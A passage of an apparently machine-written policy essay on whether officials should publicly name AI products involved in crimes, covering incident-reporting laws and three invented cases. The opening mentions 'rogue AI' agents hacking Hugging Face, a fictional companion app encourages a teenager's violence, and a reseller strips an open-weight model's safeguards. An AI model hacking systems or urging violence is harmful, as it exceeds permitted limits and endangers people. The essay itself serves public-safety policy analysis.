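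California officials said that the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the threshold (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should not have vetoed his earlier, broader bill. In November 2026 the state released recommendations that include wider incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). They are not yet law, and a US Justice Department task force is targeting California's existing AI laws (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026).

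The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definitions, including the exclusion for public information, and differs mainly in requiring faster reporting. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), a developer has 72 hours to report an incident once it has enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred. Large developers must register with the state by 1 January, and on 17 November the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has also passed a law with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

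European law has a much lower threshold for harm. It covers an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" a single death, according to the definition quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025). But the European Commission's *Article 73* applies only to providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and ordinary chatbots usually aren't classed as high-risk. The EU has also postponed the rules that define high-risk systems to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, so Article 73 will apply to almost nothing until then.

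Article 55 is more likely to cover an ordinary crime. It obliges developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, as the European Commission (2025) noted in draft guidance. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face hack, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by GovAI, a research organisation. It is less clear whether a murder planned with ChatGPT would count, because a chatbot that answers a question about guns may not have malfunctioned. The public would still have to learn the product's name from someone other than the AI Office. GovAI points out that people learned of the recent incidents from AI companies, hacked companies, independent researchers and government testers.

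Lawmakers could choose a broader definition. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) counts any event that caused or could have caused harm to individuals, which would include a single stabbing. But that would settle only what a company tells a regulator, and a sheriff would still have to decide what to tell the public.

### What a conditional rule has to settle

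The closest thing to conditional naming in AI law is a procedure the EU adopted in July 2026. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Office must send a company its preliminary findings before it rules that the company broke the AI Act. The company can see much of the evidence and offer binding commitments. The AI Office must then publish its decision, with the parties' names and any penalty.

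That suits a regulator with months to investigate a company's own conduct. Police need something faster when the only suspect is the company's customer. The rule below combines parts of existing laws with new proposals.

| Choice | Suggested rule | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Which cases justify a name | The product gave help that is hard to find elsewhere, encouraged the crime, or still endangers other users | First test adapted from SB 53; the others new |
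| If the tests are not met, or the evidence is incomplete | Withhold the name, say why, and review within 90 days and when the case closes | New |
| Who decides | A senior official, with the agreement of a second office | Senior approval from the Justice Manual; second office new |
| Strength of evidence | Two kinds of record to identify the product; the whole conversation for any claim about what it did | New |
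| Time for the company to comment | One working day on the product's identity, five on what it did | Advance notice from US product-safety law; both periods new |
| What overrides the wait | An imminent risk of death or serious injury | Wording from SB 53 and the RAISE Act; its use for naming new |
| Level of name | The product and its deployer; the developer or version only if it helps explain what happened | New |
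| What to leave out | Prompts, methods and unproven claims about cause, with a note of what is missing | Withholding methods from security practice; the note from SB 53; the rest new |
| Corrections | Within one working day, as prominently as the original | Prominence from US product-safety law; deadline new |

California's exclusion for public information is useful because it keeps officials from blaming a chatbot for facts in any encyclopaedia. But if it were applied to one fact at a time, it would also exclude workable plans assembled from public facts, which GAO's testers got chatbots to produce. Investigators should therefore compare the whole conversation, including any advice on how to combine the facts, with what a search engine would give.

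Withholding the name by default favours the company, but the reason for doing so is that officials can still release a name next month, whereas they can't take back one they have already released. Supporters of routine naming can fairly reply that far fewer people will be paying attention by then. The review dates and the published reason are meant to keep temporary withholding from becoming permanent.

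The loosest rule would let whoever is speaking at the press conference decide whether to name the product. That person can decide quickly and, if a sheriff, answers to voters, but an elected official may also gain from a dramatic headline. A stricter rule would require a senior official's approval, which federal prosecutors need before they name an uncharged party at a plea hearing. This would have changed nothing in Las Vegas, where the sheriff was the senior official. Requiring a second office to agree, such as the local prosecutor's, would at least make someone else read the evidence. The strictest rule, requiring a judge's permission, would be fairest to the company but too slow for most press conferences.

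Existing laws set a low standard of evidence for companies' reports. Article 73 requires a report when there is a "reasonable likelihood" that the system caused the incident. That standard works for a private report, because a regulator can check it before the company loses any customers. A public statement needs stronger evidence of which product was involved. Police could match the chats on a phone with the company's account records, or the company could confirm it. An app open on the suspect's screen is usually enough to identify the app, so critics may think this requirement excessive, but it doesn't always show which model the app was using.

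Before authorities say what the product did, someone must read the whole conversation, including the refusals. The Florida State suspect exchanged more than 13,000 messages with ChatGPT. A detective reading 500 messages an hour would need more than three working days to finish. The company needs time to read them too, so it gets five days to check such a claim and only one to check the product's identity. A longer period would catch more errors, but reporters would probably have the name by then.

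Companies may not use the time well. One that expects lawsuits could answer every notice with "no comment". The policy analyst Adam Thierer raised the same worry in a debate over a federal database of AI incidents, saying that reporting could open up the possibility of litigation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*. A representative of the Future Society, a non-profit organisation, argued that good reporting reduces the risk, because a company can later show that it learned from incidents and acted on them. Officials can't force a company to give a useful reply, but they can publish any they receive.

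The notice should also ask the developer to keep the chat log and the exact model version. Article 73 already bars companies from altering a high-risk system in ways that could affect later findings about the cause, unless they tell the authorities first. An early request like this might have helped investigators in Florida establish which model answered the suspect.

An emergency should shorten the wait, but officials still have time to call the company, which may be able to switch off the fault within the hour. A looser override, such as the "public interest" test in the Cyber Resilience Act, would be too broad. A leak is harder to handle, because refusing to confirm a product that a newspaper has already named looks evasive. Officials could confirm the product's identity and keep to the five days for everything else.

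How specifically authorities should name the product depends on who can act on the information. Parents need the name of the app, and other deployers need the name of the underlying model if it caused the problem. Knowing the exact version helps researchers, but it also helps people looking for weak safeguards, so police could disclose it to the developer at once, to researchers in confidence, and to the public after the developer withdraws that version.

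Supporters of open justice would prefer to publish the whole chat log, since any summary reflects its writer's choices. SB 53 offers a compromise. A developer that redacts part of a safety document must describe what kind of information is missing and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. An official could likewise say, "We have left out the suspect's questions about explosives", and keep the complete log for the court.

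A prominent correction can spread the mistake further, since some people will hear the wrong name for the first time. A quiet correction would still be worse for the company. Corrections should also cover a product's role. If detectives find in week three that the chatbot had told the suspect to stop, they should say so as publicly as they named the chatbot.

### A mass-market chatbot that gave public facts

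The people and products in all three cases are invented. A man burns down his former employer's warehouse at night, and police arrest him two days later. On his phone they find a conversation with Quillon, a chatbot with 400 million users. He had asked when the warehouse closed, when the sun set and how far away the nearest fire station was, but he hadn't mentioned a fire. A detective finds all three answers with a search engine in six minutes.

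Under the suggested rule, police would withhold the name. Quillon gave the man no help he couldn't easily have found elsewhere, didn't encourage him and poses no new danger to anyone else. Police can speak on the day of the arrest, and they don't have to notify the company because they aren't naming it. If prosecutors later use the chats in court, the name will become public there and officials can confirm it.

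> "The suspect used a general-purpose AI chatbot to look up three facts that detectives also found with a search engine in a few minutes. We are not naming the product because we have found no sign that it encouraged him or helped him in any other way."

A supporter of routine naming would object that the public cannot verify the six-minute search, and that if police name the van he hired, they should also name the chatbot. Researchers would also lose a case from their counts. Police could answer this last objection by giving the chatbot's name to a statistics agency, which would publish annual totals for each product alongside its number of users.

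Someone who favours withholding would ask why the statement mentions a chatbot at all, since police seldom announce that a suspect used a search engine. Mentioning one invites reporters to ask which it was. But the chats are evidence and may well become public, and if police also use the generic phrase for famous products, it won't signal that the product is an obscure one.

The decision would change if the man had told Quillon he wanted to burn the building down and it had answered anyway. Each fact would still be public, but the product would have helped someone who had said he wanted to commit a crime, and other users could probably get the same help.

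### A companion app still open to minors

A 16-year-old attacks a classmate with a knife, and the classmate survives. For three weeks beforehand, the teenager had talked about the classmate with a character on Pellamy, a companion app that accepts users from the age of 13. The character said that the classmate deserved to be hurt and that it would be proud of the teenager. Pellamy's maker confirms that the account is genuine but says it will need a month to investigate.

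Police first need to know whether the app would treat other children the same way. Staff at the state attorney general's office open ten test accounts and pose as teenagers with a grudge, and the app encourages violence in four of the ten conversations. That sample is too small to give a precise rate, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 74%. But if 50,000 children use the app and one in a hundred ever talks to it about hurting someone, even a 12% rate would mean the app encouraged 60 children.

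The authorities should name Pellamy the same day, because other users are still in danger and the maker hasn't acted. They should call the maker first and tell it what they plan to publish.

> "During a criminal investigation, we found that Pellamy, a companion app still open to minors, had encouraged a user to hurt someone. It did the same in four of our ten tests. We have not established whether its replies influenced any crime, but parents should keep children off the app until its maker fixes the problem."

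The statement doesn't mention the teenager, the school or the date. Local reporters may make the connection, but a future juror who reads only the warning would learn nothing about the defendant's intentions. If the maker had closed the app to minors within an hour of the call, the emergency would have been over and the usual five days would have applied. The authorities should still name the app afterwards, since parents would want to read the messages their children had already received from it.

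Supporters of withholding the name object that a small company could lose its business over ten conversations and one log, without a hearing. Curious teenagers might also download the app to see whether it is as bad as the police say. Officials could instead ask the app stores to remove the app quietly. That might stop new downloads, but it wouldn't warn parents whose children already had the app, so the argument for naming it is stronger here than in the other two cases.

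A supporter of routine naming would agree with the decision but would also want the authorities to name the company whose model Pellamy runs on, because other companion apps may use the same model. Under the rule, the authorities would tell that company at once, but name it publicly only if tests of its model in other apps produced similar replies. A parent whose child used one of those apps might reasonably feel that the public naming came too late.

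### An altered open-weight model sold under a reseller's name

Prosecutors charge a woman with defrauding 60 pensioners of $900,000 by posing as their grandchildren in messages. She wrote the messages with Brackwater, a service that costs $40 a month and is still accepting customers. Its anonymous owners advertise that they have removed its safeguards. An engineer at a reputable company recognises the style of the company's open-weight model, Sorrel, in Brackwater's replies but can't prove the connection.

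The woman's receipts and login records identify Brackwater well enough to name it, and a service sold for its lack of safeguards would easily pass the first test. Prosecutors should still wait, because naming it would advertise it to other fraudsters. The tests therefore need an exception. If naming a product would mainly bring it criminal customers, officials should delay naming it until they have tried to close the service.

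Prosecutors should not notify Brackwater either. Advance notice protects a company whose customer misused its product, but Brackwater's owners may be accomplices who would destroy their records. Prosecutors should instead tell Sorrel's developer, the companies that process Brackwater's payments and host its website, and other police forces. They can warn the public about the scam on the day they announce the charges.

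> "Prosecutors allege that the defendant used a paid AI service, sold without the usual safeguards, to write messages posing as victims' grandchildren. We are withholding the service's name while it still accepts customers. Anyone who gets an urgent request for money from a relative should call that relative before paying."

Once police shut Brackwater down, they should name it. They should add Sorrel only if evidence from the seized computers confirms the link, and should say that someone other than its developer altered and sold the model. Whether the developer also deserves criticism depends partly on how hard Sorrel's safeguards were to remove. The European Union's ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, in force since 2 December 2026, suggests a standard. Under its preamble, safeguards should withstand foreseeable attempts to get round them "without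 significant technical modification". If Brackwater's owners had to retrain the model, the developer could say it met that standard. If they only changed a line in a settings file, other developers and their customers should hear how easily the safeguards were removed.

A supporter of routine naming would object that the people most likely to buy from Brackwater probably know about it already, while bank staff and other victims don't. The owners could also keep moving the service from one host to another, and prosecutors would then withhold the name for years, renewing the decision every 90 days. Telling banks privately would help with the first problem. Prosecutors could address the second by publishing the name once the service was so well known among criminals that the announcement would bring it few new customers, though they would have trouble judging when that was.

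Someone who favours withholding would accept the delay but oppose ever naming Sorrel, because its developer didn't sell the service and can't recall the copies, and because the next reseller would learn which model to start from. This objection is strongest if the safeguards were easy to remove, but that is also when Sorrel's other users most need to know.
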